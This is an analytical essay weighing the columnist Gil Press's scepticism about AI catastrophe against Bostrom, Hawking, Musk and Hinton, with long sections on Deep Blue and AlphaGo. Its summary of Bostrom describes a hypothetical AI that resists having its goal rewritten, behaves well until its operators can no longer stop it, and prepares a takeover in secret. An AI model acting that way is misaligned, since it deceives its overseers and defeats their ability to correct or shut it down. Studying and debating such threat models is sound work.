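# Gil Press's criticism of warnings about superintelligence and AI catastrophe

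## Who is Gil Press, and which warnings about AI is he answering?

Gil Press is a columnist and marketing consultant who writes about technology and the history of computing. His column for the business magazine Forbes goes back to at least 2012, and artificial intelligence became one of its regular subjects. As an AI-risk sceptic, he thinks warnings of AI catastrophe are mistaken or greatly overstated. He attributes the fear that machines will overpower humanity more to science fiction, exaggerated claims and a wrong idea of the mind than to anything computers do. The warnings he answers come from a philosopher, a physicist, a businessman and, since 2023, some of the scientists who built the technology.

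### Press and his outlets

Press came to AI from work on data. He held senior marketing and research posts at the research organisation NORC, Digital Equipment Corporation and the storage company EMC, then ran his own consultancy, gPress. Two of his projects tried to measure how much information the world produces, one with the University of California, Berkeley in 2000 and one with the research firm IDC in 2007. Press says that through these projects he "launched the Big Data conversation". Foreign Policy's author note, *Gil Press*, lists two of his blogs, What's The Big Data? and Pressed Data. Another, The Story of Information, covers history. In *All posts by Gil Press*, on a blog of the Association for Computing Machinery, he offered short histories of data science and big data and asked readers to send him milestones he had missed.

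Press usually introduces a subject through a historical milestone. Posts on the history blog The Story of Information, also called InfoStory, tend to open with "Today in" and a year, such as 1936 for Alan Turing's paper on computable numbers or 1999 for the release of Napster. In his columns, he builds an argument from an event that happened that week in history, comparing what people wrote about it then with the excitement of the present. One of his AI posts on InfoStory starts with Lord Byron's speech of 27 February 1812 and ends with a discussion of machines and jobs.

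Press's Forbes columns are signed opinion from a well-read practitioner, and carry neither the authority of Forbes's reporters nor that of a research journal. A repost of a timeline of AI by Press (2017) keeps the Forbes label, which calls him a "contributor" and adds that contributors' opinions "are their own". Contributors are freelancers with a page on the Forbes site, outside its newsroom. The trade newsletter MediaSurvey dates their recruitment to about 2010 and refers to "cattle calls". Another issue of MediaSurvey relayed word that Forbes had asked contributors to be clearer about conflicts of interest, and reviewed the disclosures of those who cover AI. Press was also prolific, with 99 pieces in 2016, and wrote a good deal about start-ups and their funding. He works in marketing, which is a reason to look for disclosures, although a technology marketer would seem to have little to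 gain from encouraging doubt about AI.

### Superintelligence, AGI and existential risk

*Superintelligence* means a machine intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it does only one thing. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a lower standard, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a human. People often treat the two as the same. Quillette (2024), looking back on ten years of debate, listed "singularity", "strong AI" and AGI as other names for superintelligence. The difference matters here because someone can believe that AGI is near, or already present, and still doubt that anything far beyond it will follow.

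The term AGI is itself vague. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote that definition as one of many and complain that each suits the interests of whoever offers it. The vagueness mattered in September 2026, when Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman largely agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. On one benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, the same model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

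An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Because the ruin must be permanent, a war that killed a billion people would not count if civilisation recovered. The definition might well include a future in which everyone lived on comfortably but never again had a say in what happened to them.

The idea that connects these terms goes back at least to 1964, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses humans in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. *Reading Speculations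 Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) quotes the passage, including Good's remark that "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Good later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

### Bostrom's argument

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, expanded Good's page into a book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). Quillette credits it, more than any other book, with moving worries about AI safety from "silly" to "serious". A critic could reject one part of its central argument and still accept the others.

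Bostrom begins with speed. He treats the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as a ratio:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the "optimization power" (the amount of skilled effort going into improving it) and R is the "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to improve further). While human engineers supply the effort, O rises slowly. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, O rises with I. If O is proportional to I and R stays constant, growth is exponential. Growth is faster if R falls, and it stalls if R climbs steeply. Bostrom thought an abrupt rise was more likely, and concluded that the first system to undergo it might gain a lead that nobody else could close.

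The next idea is the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means to ends, and that skill does not determine the ends. A system could be brilliant at making paperclips and care about nothing else. If the thesis is right, we can't count on a sufficiently clever machine to see that its goal is foolish and drop it, though the thesis is not a prediction that machines will have foolish goals.

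From there Bostrom argues that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones, which he calls *instrumental convergence*. Whatever its final goal, a system will usually achieve more of it if it continues to exist, keeps its present goals, thinks better, and has better technology and more resources. These intermediate goals explain why a system would resist correction. Suppose the paperclip maker predicts a million paperclips if its operators leave it alone and none if they rewrite its goal. It scores both futures by its current goal, so it has a reason to prevent the rewrite. The argument doesn't require the machine to feel hatred, fear death, wish for freedom or be conscious, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence deliberately leaves open whether the machine has any inner experience.

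Choosing a better goal may not solve the problem, because a powerful system can follow a plain instruction in a harmful way. In one of Bostrom's examples, a system told to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins. It might understand that its makers meant something else, but have no goal that made it act on what they meant. Testing would not show that a system is safe either, because a dangerous system that knew it was still weak would do best to behave well until its operators could no longer stop it. Bostrom calls that moment the *treacherous turn*. If he is right, good behaviour in the laboratory is not enough to tell a safe system from a dangerous one.

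Bostrom also sketches how a takeover might happen. He writes that a superintelligent system would not adopt a plan so stupid that present-day humans can already foresee its failure, which rules out many science-fiction stories in which the humans win. He expected the system to prepare in secret, and thought that people might die as a side effect of large construction projects rather than because the machine had singled them out as enemies. Others who write on AI safety make a similar point. The sceptic Michael Shermer charged that prophecies of AI doom rest on a false analogy between human and computer nature. According to a reply in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warnings against this analogy are among the most common in the field's literature.

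An effective reply to Bostrom therefore has to refute one of his premises. It might show that no machine can reach the required level, that improvement gets harder too quickly for anyone to pull far ahead, that capable systems do not pursue goals as single-mindedly as he assumes, or that people can find and correct bad goals in time. Showing that films have shaped the public's picture of dangerous machines refutes none of these premises, though it may explain why the argument found such a ready audience. A critic in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* similarly called the whole matter religion, with an "end-of-days scenario" attached. That too describes the believers and does not address the premises.

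### From Musk and Hawking to Hinton

The book reached a wide public partly through Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. In 2014 Musk recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was "Potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. That October he compared work on AI to "summoning the demon", and he soon gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which funds research on such dangers. Musk offered hardly any argument of his own in these remarks. Fortune (2015), which reported the October remark and the donation, contrasted Musk and Hawking with technologists and economists who thought the fears overblown.

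Stephen Hawking, the Cambridge physicist, told the BBC in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" because it would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, while slow biological evolution held humans back. This is Good's intelligence explosion without Bostrom's account of goals, so it explains why machines might overtake people but not why they would harm them. Hawking's warning was about future AI, and according to CIO's *Stephen Hawking says AI could 'end human race'*, he saw no threat in the AI of the day. Earlier that year, in a newspaper article prompted by the film *Transcendence*, he and three other scientists had warned against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. A survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, summarised in World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*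 (2014), also found a strong expectation that machines would do most human professions at least as well as a typical person some time this century, though the scientists were very uncertain when.

Geoffrey Hinton was harder to dismiss as an outsider. He shared the 2018 Turing Award and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the layers of simple connected units behind today's AI. For most of his career, Hinton believed that computer models were weaker than the brain, according to MIT Sloan's report on a conference where he spoke in May 2023. By then, days after the news of his departure from Google, he considered AI a fairly imminent "existential threat". Gardels, the editor of Noema magazine, dates the change to an "epiphany" Hinton had when OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring.

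Hinton's reasons came from how machines learn. The largest language models had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain but held far more general knowledge than any one person, which suggested to him that their learning procedure might be better than the brain's. Thousands of copies of a digital model can also study different material and pool the changes in their connections, whereas people have to share knowledge slowly, in words. These points concern capability. On motive, Hinton agreed with Bostrom. He told the New Yorker that getting more control is a subgoal "that helps with almost all goals" and that nobody knows how to stop a machine from pursuing it (Rothman 2023, *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*).

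On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no mechanism, date or probability, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. That limits its value as evidence, but the signatures did show that people inside the field worried about extinction too.

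Hinton has not softened his warnings since. In a 2025 CBS interview, he said AGI might come within ten years or less and, according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, warned that AI could take control of humans. In his Time essay, *Geoffrey Hinton: AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution*, he writes that experts expect machines to be much smarter than people at almost everything within the next 20 years. By June 2026, according to the headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, he was saying that the new beings will be much smarter than us, "and soon".

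Musk has been less consistent. He helped to found OpenAI, left it in 2018, and in 2023 signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI. A year later, Fortune (2024) reported that he was seeking billions from investors for his own AI company, xAI. He still acknowledged a risk when xAI launched its model Grok 4 in July 2025, saying that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that even if it were not, he would like to be alive to see it. By November 2026, other Silicon Valley leaders believed that AI was already driving change faster than humans could keep up, as Kahn (2026) described in *Welcome to the singularity*.

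### Whom Press answers by name

Press made his case in two Forbes columns from early 2018, which he reposted on his history blog. InfoStory's *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* (2018) is about IBM's chess computer, and InfoStory's *2001* (2018) is about Kubrick's film. Neither column names Bostrom, Musk, Hawking or Hinton, and none of the four appears in the titles or opening lines of the AI posts that the blog lists. The people Press quotes at length are the newspaper columnist Charles Krauthammer, who was alarmed by Deep Blue in 1997, and Arthur C. Clarke, who worked on the story of *2001*. When the columns appeared, Bostrom's book had been out for four years, and Musk's and Hawking's remarks for nearly as long. Hinton didn't give his reasons for changing his mind until five years later, so only Press's later writing on AGI could address them.

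## Why does Press trace fear of killer machines to fiction and a mistaken view of the mind?

Press has two explanations for the fear of killer machines. In April 2018, on the fiftieth anniversary of the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, he blamed the film's murderous computer, HAL 9000. Two months earlier, he had blamed the belief that a mind is only a very complicated machine. He thinks people who believe this mistake *brute force* for the beginnings of human intelligence. Brute force means calculating quickly over very many possibilities without insight into the problem. Both explanations concern why people are afraid, and Press writes less in his columns about whether the fear is justified.

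### HAL 9000 and Arthur C. Clarke

In the film, HAL kills all the astronauts on a mission to Jupiter except Dave Bowman, who defeats it. Press writes in his April column on InfoStory that the film undoubtedly helped to spread belief in sentient machines with "killer instincts". Leaver, in *Early Artificial Intelligence Films*, calls HAL still the most widely recognised representation of AI in popular culture. But people can recognise HAL without believing in such machines, and Press cites no survey or other evidence of what audiences came to believe.

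The column also contains evidence that the belief is older than HAL. Press quotes Arthur C. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future*, which he dates to 1962, six years before the film. In it, Clarke complained about the popular idea that intelligent machines must be hostile, and he blamed comic strips and low-grade science fiction for it. HAL may therefore have spread the idea but could not have started it. This does little to weaken Press's general case, since Clarke also blamed fiction.

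Clarke had a different basis for his own prediction, in the same book, that "the machine is going to take over". He argued that primitive tools caused the apemen who used them to evolve into *Homo sapiens*, and that the apemen then died out. Technology now evolves much faster than biology, so he expected our tools to succeed us. This argument may be bad evolutionary theory, but the fact that Clarke wrote fiction doesn't settle whether it is sound.

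Press says that talk of machines taking over has returned whenever engineers added another "human-like" capability to them. His example in the April column is Ken Jennings, who lost to IBM's Watson computer on *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Jennings wrote that his defeat had a happy ending, at least until the system became sentient and worked out the nuclear launch codes. He was surely joking, so his remark is weak evidence for a fifty-year pattern.

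Press then sets Clarke's prediction beside Clarke's dismissal of malevolent machines as "absurd". Clarke thought that people who imagine hostile machines are projecting their own aggression onto them, and that more intelligent beings are more cooperative. The two passages can be reconciled, because one species can replace another without hating it, but Clarke's analogy puts humans in the place of the apemen. His reassurance depends on intelligence making machines cooperative, which contradicts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Clarke gives no argument for this assumption in the lines Press quotes.

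Clarke has a stronger case about aggression, which he thought humans had "inherited from the jungle". The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will act on AI systems too and give them drives for dominance and self-preservation. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian, and they find the argument unconvincing as it stands. Bostrom, however, relies on instrumental convergence, not on inherited drives. Quillette's *Why AI is not about to go feral* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the point: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." The essay objects that this reasoning makes contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation go together. If that objection is right, it damages Bostrom's case without relying on any comparison to HAL.

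HAL may not be a good example of killer instincts. Press quotes the writer Piers Bizony, who observed in Nature that HAL puts the mission above the crew's safety, and asked why no one had programmed that idea out of it. Bizony thought automated news feeds and semi-autonomous weapons raised similar questions. On this reading, HAL kills because its makers gave it the wrong priorities, which is close to Bostrom's worry, and Press does not answer the point.

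Press gives his own view just before that quotation. He calls it a "materialistic fantasy" to think that tools will match or surpass human intelligence and yet do no harm, and adds, "Or maybe not, on both counts". He clearly doubts that machines will match human intelligence. It is harder to tell whether he thinks computers might do harm after all or could never do it on their own, because his next words could mean either.

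The column ends by asking whether we should guard against AI systems supplanting us, and whether the absence of anything like HAL after fifty years suggests that no machine can replicate something fundamental about intelligence. Both questions follow an ellipsis in the quotation from Bizony, and nothing in the repost marks a return to Press's own words. They are probably Bizony's, though the layout doesn't settle it, so they are poor evidence of what Press believes. Fifty years without a HAL shows that building one is difficult, but it can't show that building one is impossible.

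### Deep Blue and the bug

The February column compares two reactions to machines that beat champions. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and the columnist Charles Krauthammer told his readers to be afraid. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and Cade Metz wrote in Wired that one of its moves had shown something like understanding. Press thinks both writers mistook brute-force computation for a mind.

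The label "brute force" is fair for Deep Blue. Early chess programmers could try to make a program recognise patterns and form strategies as people do, or have it look at all positions to a certain depth as fast as possible. The Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge* calls the second approach "brute force", and IBM's *Deep Blue* uses the same phrase for the company's machine. IBM also hired grandmasters and improved the evaluation function, the formula that scores a position, so Deep Blue had a good deal of human chess knowledge as well as speed.

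Press gives that speed as 200 million moves a second, "or 50 billion positions" in the three minutes allowed for a move. The multiplication is wrong:

200,000,000 positions per second × 180 seconds = 36,000,000,000 positions

Fifty billion would take 250 seconds. Krauthammer's 1997 essay for the Weekly Standard, now online at the Washington Examiner as *Be Afraid*, gives the correct figure of 36 billion. Press's argument doesn't depend on the difference.

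A more important problem is Press's reading of Krauthammer. Press writes that one move in Game 2 was the "lightning flash" that revealed the terrors to come, but Krauthammer used the phrase of the whole game. Kasparov had steered it into a closed position, where the pieces are locked in and there is little to calculate. Computers usually played aimlessly in such positions, but Deep Blue slowly overpowered Kasparov, and a grandmaster who was commentating could not say where he had gone wrong. Krauthammer knew and said that the machine only calculated. He was alarmed that calculation alone had produced play that looked like judgement, so reminding him that Deep Blue relied on brute force only repeats his premise.

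Both men quote Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, who said that the team had made no effort to emulate human thought. Press infers that the startling moves "may have been just a bug in the software". That doesn't follow, because a search that works as intended can still find good moves its programmers never foresaw.

Deep Blue did have a bug, but it occurred in Game 1, which Kasparov won. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, recalled in an interview with Foo (2014), *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that Deep Blue was losing near the end of the game when it switched at the last second to a random and very bad move, and the team gave up. IBM fixed the bug before the next game, according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*. Campbell suspected that the odd move led Kasparov to overestimate the machine. Kasparov, through an aide, called the idea ridiculous.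 TIME shared Press's confusion when it suggested that the bug might explain the un-machine-like move that had upset Kasparov.

Ordinary search explains bishop to e4, the move that most astonished Kasparov in Game 2. The computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat report in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that the machine spent about 15 minutes on it, five times its usual allotment. It first ranked a queen move that won material highest, but further search showed that Kasparov would get good compensation. Bishop to e4 kept the gain without giving him that compensation, and all of this was within Deep Blue's search depth. At the end of the same game, Deep Blue missed a drawing line that ran slightly deeper. Kasparov also missed it and resigned a drawn position.

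This account refutes what Press said about the bug, though it supports his point about brute force. Schaeffer and Plaat shared his low opinion of the coverage, and accused the news media of creating a "false image of a technological monster" and playing on their audience's fear of the unknown.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Press's comparison of Krauthammer with Metz works only in part. Metz may have read too much into one of AlphaGo's moves, but it didn't frighten him. Press quotes Metz's claim that Move 37 of the second game showed that AlphaGo understands, "or at least appears to mimic understanding". He stops just before Metz tells readers not to weep for humanity and denies that the machines had begun an "inexorable rise to power". Those lines appear in The Loop's *What the AI behind AlphaGo can teach us about being human* (2017).

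Press argues that AlphaGo was brute force too, mainly by citing its hardware of 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. He also calls deep neural networks "brute force statistical analysis software". The hardware was enormous, but its size doesn't show how the program used it.

In principle, a computer could solve chess or Go by checking every possible sequence of moves. There are roughly b^d sequences, where b is the number of legal moves in a position and d is the length of a game. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives b as about 35 and d as about 80 for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. That makes more than 10^123 sequences in chess and more than 10^359 in Go. No computer can check them all, so a program has to limit which sequences it searches and how far it follows them. Deep Blue searched very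 widely and scored the positions it reached with a formula written by people. AlphaGo relied on two neural networks that had learned from games.

Its *policy network* gives each legal move a probability. The researchers trained it on 30 million positions from human games, until it could predict the expert's move 57% of the time. The *value network* estimates who will win from a given position, and it learned from 30 million positions in games that the system played against itself. AlphaGo then plays out many simulated games from the current position. At each step of a simulation it takes the move with the highest value of

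Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through that move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search tries promising moves first. As N grows, the bonus u shrinks and the results count for more. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

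As a result, Silver and colleagues report, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in its 2015 match against the European champion, Fan Hui, than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. According to Okun, David Silver said at a later Go summit in China that the version that beat Lee studied 100,000 moves a second. That is 2,000 times fewer than IBM's figure for Deep Blue, and fewer than the 160,000 positions a second that the chess machine Belle could examine by 1980. Press could fairly reply that each of AlphaGo's evaluations took far more computation, which Silver and colleagues acknowledge.

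Google Research's *AlphaGo* describes the search as "much more human-like" than earlier ones, but a company may be expected to say that about its product. An experiment without the search gives a better reason to doubt Press's label. The researchers took a policy network that had improved by playing against itself and let it choose moves without looking ahead. It won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations for every move. The network therefore did not win by examining more possibilities than its opponent.

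"Brute force" could still describe the training, which used millions of positions, but only in the sense of "a great deal of computation". In that sense, the term no longer implies that the finished system lacks insight, as Press needed it to.

There is also no sign that Move 37 was a bug. AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play it, according to Google Arts & Culture. With so low a P, the bonus would have helped the move very little, so its simulated results must have been good enough to make up for it.

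### A result that brute force was unlikely to find

By 2026 there were harder cases for Press than board games. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of complex numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant shows whether such a map can be reversed near a given point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map can be reversed. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the map. They checked the counterexample with the proof assistant Isabelle.

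The mathematician Terence Tao explained the example the next day on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It is easy to check that the determinant is −2 everywhere and that the map nevertheless sends three different points to the same place, so it can't be reversed. Finding the example is harder. The polynomials have degree seven, so the determinant could have had degree 18, and about 1,300 of its coefficients had to be exactly zero. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao judged the example "highly unlikely to be located by brute force".

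This is strong evidence against the idea that impressive results from computers must come from trying possibilities very fast, but weaker evidence of understanding. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, complain that AI systems, including this one, do not explain their answers. They could account for which combinations of variables appear in the map, but not for their coefficients. The geometric explanation came afterwards. Tao builds the map from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic splits into such a pair in three ways, which is why three inputs can share one output. Even so, Tao had no completely satisfactory geometric reason for one crucial step.

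Press's best reply is therefore that performance does not prove understanding. A machine can produce a correct and surprising answer, and people may still have to work out why it is correct. This is a good reply to Krauthammer, who thought a machine had proved artificial intelligence in chess by passing a version of the Turing test, meaning that observers couldn't tell it from a person.

### Materialism, understanding and danger

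Press thinks that people overlook the simple explanation because they are materialists about the mind. They believe that physical processes alone produce thought, so they expect that enough artificial neurons would think too. Krauthammer, for example, argued that Kasparov's intuition comes from neurons firing, and asked why silicon couldn't do what carbon does. In the February column on InfoStory, Press comments that "We are all materialists now. Or almost all of us", and refers readers elsewhere for a different view. He dislikes the materialist premise but gives no argument against it.

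Press may not need an argument against materialism. If physical processes produce thought, then some physical things can think, but it doesn't follow that a digital computer can. *Artificial intelligence is an oxymoron* traces the field to the assumption that intelligence sits in a brain separable from the body, and stresses what an organic body contributes in new situations. A materialist could accept all of this. Press would have a stronger case against thinking machines if he attacked the step from brains to computers rather than materialism.

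Krauthammer, too, feared machines that lacked a full inner life. In 1997 he put self-awareness and autonomous will perhaps a few centuries away, and suspected that machines would never feel pain or joy. He thought a powerful reasoner without feelings would be the "most terrifying of all". (He later changed his mind about feelings. In a column on Kasparov's match against the program Fritz, he expected its successors to feel embarrassment one day, since people are "just cleverly arranged carbon" and they feel.) He was also disturbed to hear Campbell say that nobody could know for sure why Deep Blue had made a particular move, a problem that sceptics still have to address even if machines have no minds.

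Danger does not depend on understanding in Press's sense. One of Bostrom's own examples involves no thought at all. Two researchers, Bird and Layzell, used evolutionary software to design a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. According to How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots*, the software instead produced a radio, which used the circuit board's tracks as an antenna to pick up and amplify a faint signal from nearby machines. The circuit was harmless, but the software had met its target in a way that nobody intended.

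Understanding could still matter indirectly. If a machine without it fails whenever circumstances are unfamiliar, it is unlikely to outwit people who are trying to stop it. But that is a claim about performance, which experiments can test and no theory of the mind can settle in advance. Prospect's *The next move* gave a more direct reason to be calm about Deep Blue. The essay answered those who asked what the machines would do next by saying that people make the moves, because Deep Blue could do nothing interesting except produce the next move in a game of chess. It had no goal beyond the board and no means of acting beyond it. A later system would be safe for the same reason only if its makers gave it equally narrow goals and as little control over anything else.

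## Do earlier false alarms and exaggerated claims count against today's warnings?

Press ends his column on Deep Blue, reposted on InfoStory, with the advice "Beware of fake AI news and be less afraid." Someone who disagrees with his view of the mind and believes that machines could think might still take this advice, because people have been frightened of new machines many times before and the companies that build them exaggerate. Press never sets out this argument from history in one place, but most of the material for it is in his Forbes columns from early 2018.

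### Machines and jobs since 1812

*Debating the Impact of AI on Jobs* (2018) opens with Byron's first speech in the House of Lords, in which he defended workers who were breaking textile machinery. The government wanted to make this a capital crime. Press then cites the sociologist Daniel Bell, who in 1956 complained of "wild fears" about automation and thought predictions of factories without workers "silly". He also cites the economist Robert Heilbroner, who in 1965 expected machines gradually to make human labour redundant. Press ends with another economist, Hal Varian, who worried instead in 2018 that too few workers would be left to support the retiring baby boomers, and thought automation was coming "just in time".

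Press comments little and gives no employment figures. He calls these debates "perennial", and his quotations suggest that each generation has the same fear and that it does not come true. Heilbroner's forecast fits this pattern, since it was still reasonable to worry about a labour shortage half a century later.

Byron and Bell fit it less well. Byron conceded that in good times the machines might have benefited the masters without hurting the men, but he argued that with trade bad and goods rotting in warehouses, they made existing distress worse. Later growth in employment doesn't refute that claim, which was about particular workers in a particular slump. Bell, despite his mockery, thought many older workers might never find suitable jobs again. In *Yesterday's Futures of Work* (2018), Press also quotes Kevin Binfield, who edited the Luddites' writings, on their first frame-breaking attack,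 in Nottinghamshire in March 1811. The attackers objected to cheap, shoddy stockings and to employers who hired workers without a full apprenticeship. On this account they were not predicting the end of work, so it is hard to say they raised a false alarm.

In the column on jobs, Press also credits the mathematician Ada Lovelace with anticipating Amara's law, which says that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. If the maxim is right, decades of disappointment with AI are no reason to expect little from it later. Press gives more weight to Lovelace's remark that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". He takes it to show that AI can throw new light on what people know but never develop knowledge from scratch. That claim is hard to reconcile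 with the 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Claude Fable helped to find.

### The price of a false alarm

Press's best reason for resisting alarm is what it leads people to do. In *Reacting to New Technologies* (2018), he describes how the United States came to regulate radio. By 1926 the country had 536 broadcasting stations, but the government had set aside only 89 wavelengths for them. Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which created a federal commission to regulate broadcasting in the public interest. Senator Key Pittman said that in his 14 years in the Senate, it had never faced a question its members could know so little about. He also said that most of the telegrams he received each day in favour of the bill came from people who knew nothing about it.

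Press concludes that regulation stopped the masses from using radio, and that they had nothing like it again until the web arrived six decades later. Hasty laws about a poorly understood technology can do lasting damage, so his point is serious even for someone who thinks AI carries some risk of catastrophe. But Congress was responding to a real problem, since there were about six stations to each wavelength, and the episode is therefore better evidence that legislators chose a bad remedy than that the alarm was false.

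The same column includes a case of false reassurance. In February 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll wrote in Newsweek that the internet was "oversold". He answered "Baloney" to those who expected it to change commerce and government, and was sure that no online database would replace the daily newspaper. Press points out that the owners of the news media believed this too, and failed to foresee blogs or a platform like Facebook. Stoll had been online for two decades and was right that there was a lot of hype. But he wrongly assumed that something so oversold would change little, and Press's readers could easily make the same mistake about AI.

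Press asks for evidence before he will accept that a technology does harm. He complains in the column that a long Wired article about Facebook gave no data showing that fake news had changed how people voted. He then cites a study by Wendy Hall, Ramine Tinati and Will Jennings, who concluded that our ability to understand the effect of social networks on democracy was "currently very limited". Press treats this as good news for Facebook, and says the belief that fake news can sway elections is itself fake news. The study doesn't support that claim, because an effect that nobody can measure well may be large or small. Similarly, a lack of proof that AI is dangerous would be a reason to doubt confident predictions of doom, but it wouldn't prove that AI is safe.

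In *From Social Security to Social Anxiety*, also from early 2018, Press compares blaming Facebook for fake news to blaming newspaper boys for what the partisan papers of the nineteenth century printed. "Somehow, American democracy survived," he adds. This is a fair point about democracy, because democracies have collapsed elsewhere and people lived to describe it. It would be a weak reply to warnings of extinction, because anyone looking back over history will find that humans have survived, whether the past risks were small or large.

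Unlike some other sceptics, Press does not argue in any of these columns that talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI does now. That argument would fit poorly with his view that people also exaggerate the harm Facebook does now.

### What a bad record can show

Put together from these columns, the argument from history would run roughly as follows:

1. People have greeted new machines with alarm for two hundred years.
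2. Those alarms were false or greatly exaggerated.
3. Today's alarm about AI is of the same kind, and it feeds on exaggerated claims about what the machines can do.
4. Today's alarm is therefore probably false or greatly exaggerated.

The record is more mixed than this argument needs, but a bigger difficulty is that today's alarm may be of a different kind. Neither the column on jobs nor the one on reactions to technology mentions extinction or a takeover by machines. General forecasts of mass unemployment failed because cheaper goods left people with money to spend on other things and employers found new uses for labour. If Bostrom's premises are true, no similar adjustment would protect people from a capable system with a harmful goal. Press could choose a closer comparison, such as Krauthammer's alarm at Deep Blue, but Krauthammer thought that machines with a will of their own might be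 centuries away, so his prediction has not had time to fail.

Detailed knowledge of today's models can't settle the matter either, because the argument is about systems that nobody has built yet. People on both sides therefore argue from history, and much of their disagreement is about which history applies. Someone who compares AI with the stocking frame and the radio will expect society to adapt. Arthur C. Clarke compared it with the tools that, in his view, turned apemen into humans and left no apemen behind. History alone can't settle which comparison is right.

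Repeated false alarms do make a warning less informative. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much:

odds of danger after a warning = odds before it × h / f

Here h is the chance that forecasters would give the warning if the danger were real, and f is the chance that they would give it if there were no danger. Suppose a reader initially gives the danger a probability of 1%. If h is 90% and f is 30%, the warning triples the odds and raises the probability to about 3%. If h and f are both 90%, the warning provides no evidence and the probability stays at 1%.

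It does not fall below 1%, however. False alarms make the people who raise them less credible, but they do not make the danger less likely. Press's advice to be less afraid therefore suits readers who became afraid because famous people told them to be. It has much less force for those who examined Bostrom's premises and found them plausible, since an argument is no weaker because alarmists support it. Heilbroner's mistake about labour in 1965 is also no guide to the judgement of Hinton, who for most of his career thought computer models were weaker than the brain.

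### Exaggeration by the people who build the machines

Press has a stronger case against the companies. His February 2018 column *The Undaunted Ambition of American Entrepreneurs and Inventors and the Incredible Hype They Generate* covered the rise of IBM, the early computer ENIAC and the "renewed fascination with so-called artificial intelligence". That same month he accused Google's programmers of not dissuading anyone from the belief that they were creating human-like machines, and of often promoting it. The only exception he knew of at Google was Peter Norvig, who belonged to neither of its leading AI teams. Press quotes no Google programmer to support this, though Google's own description of AlphaGo's search would have helped his case.

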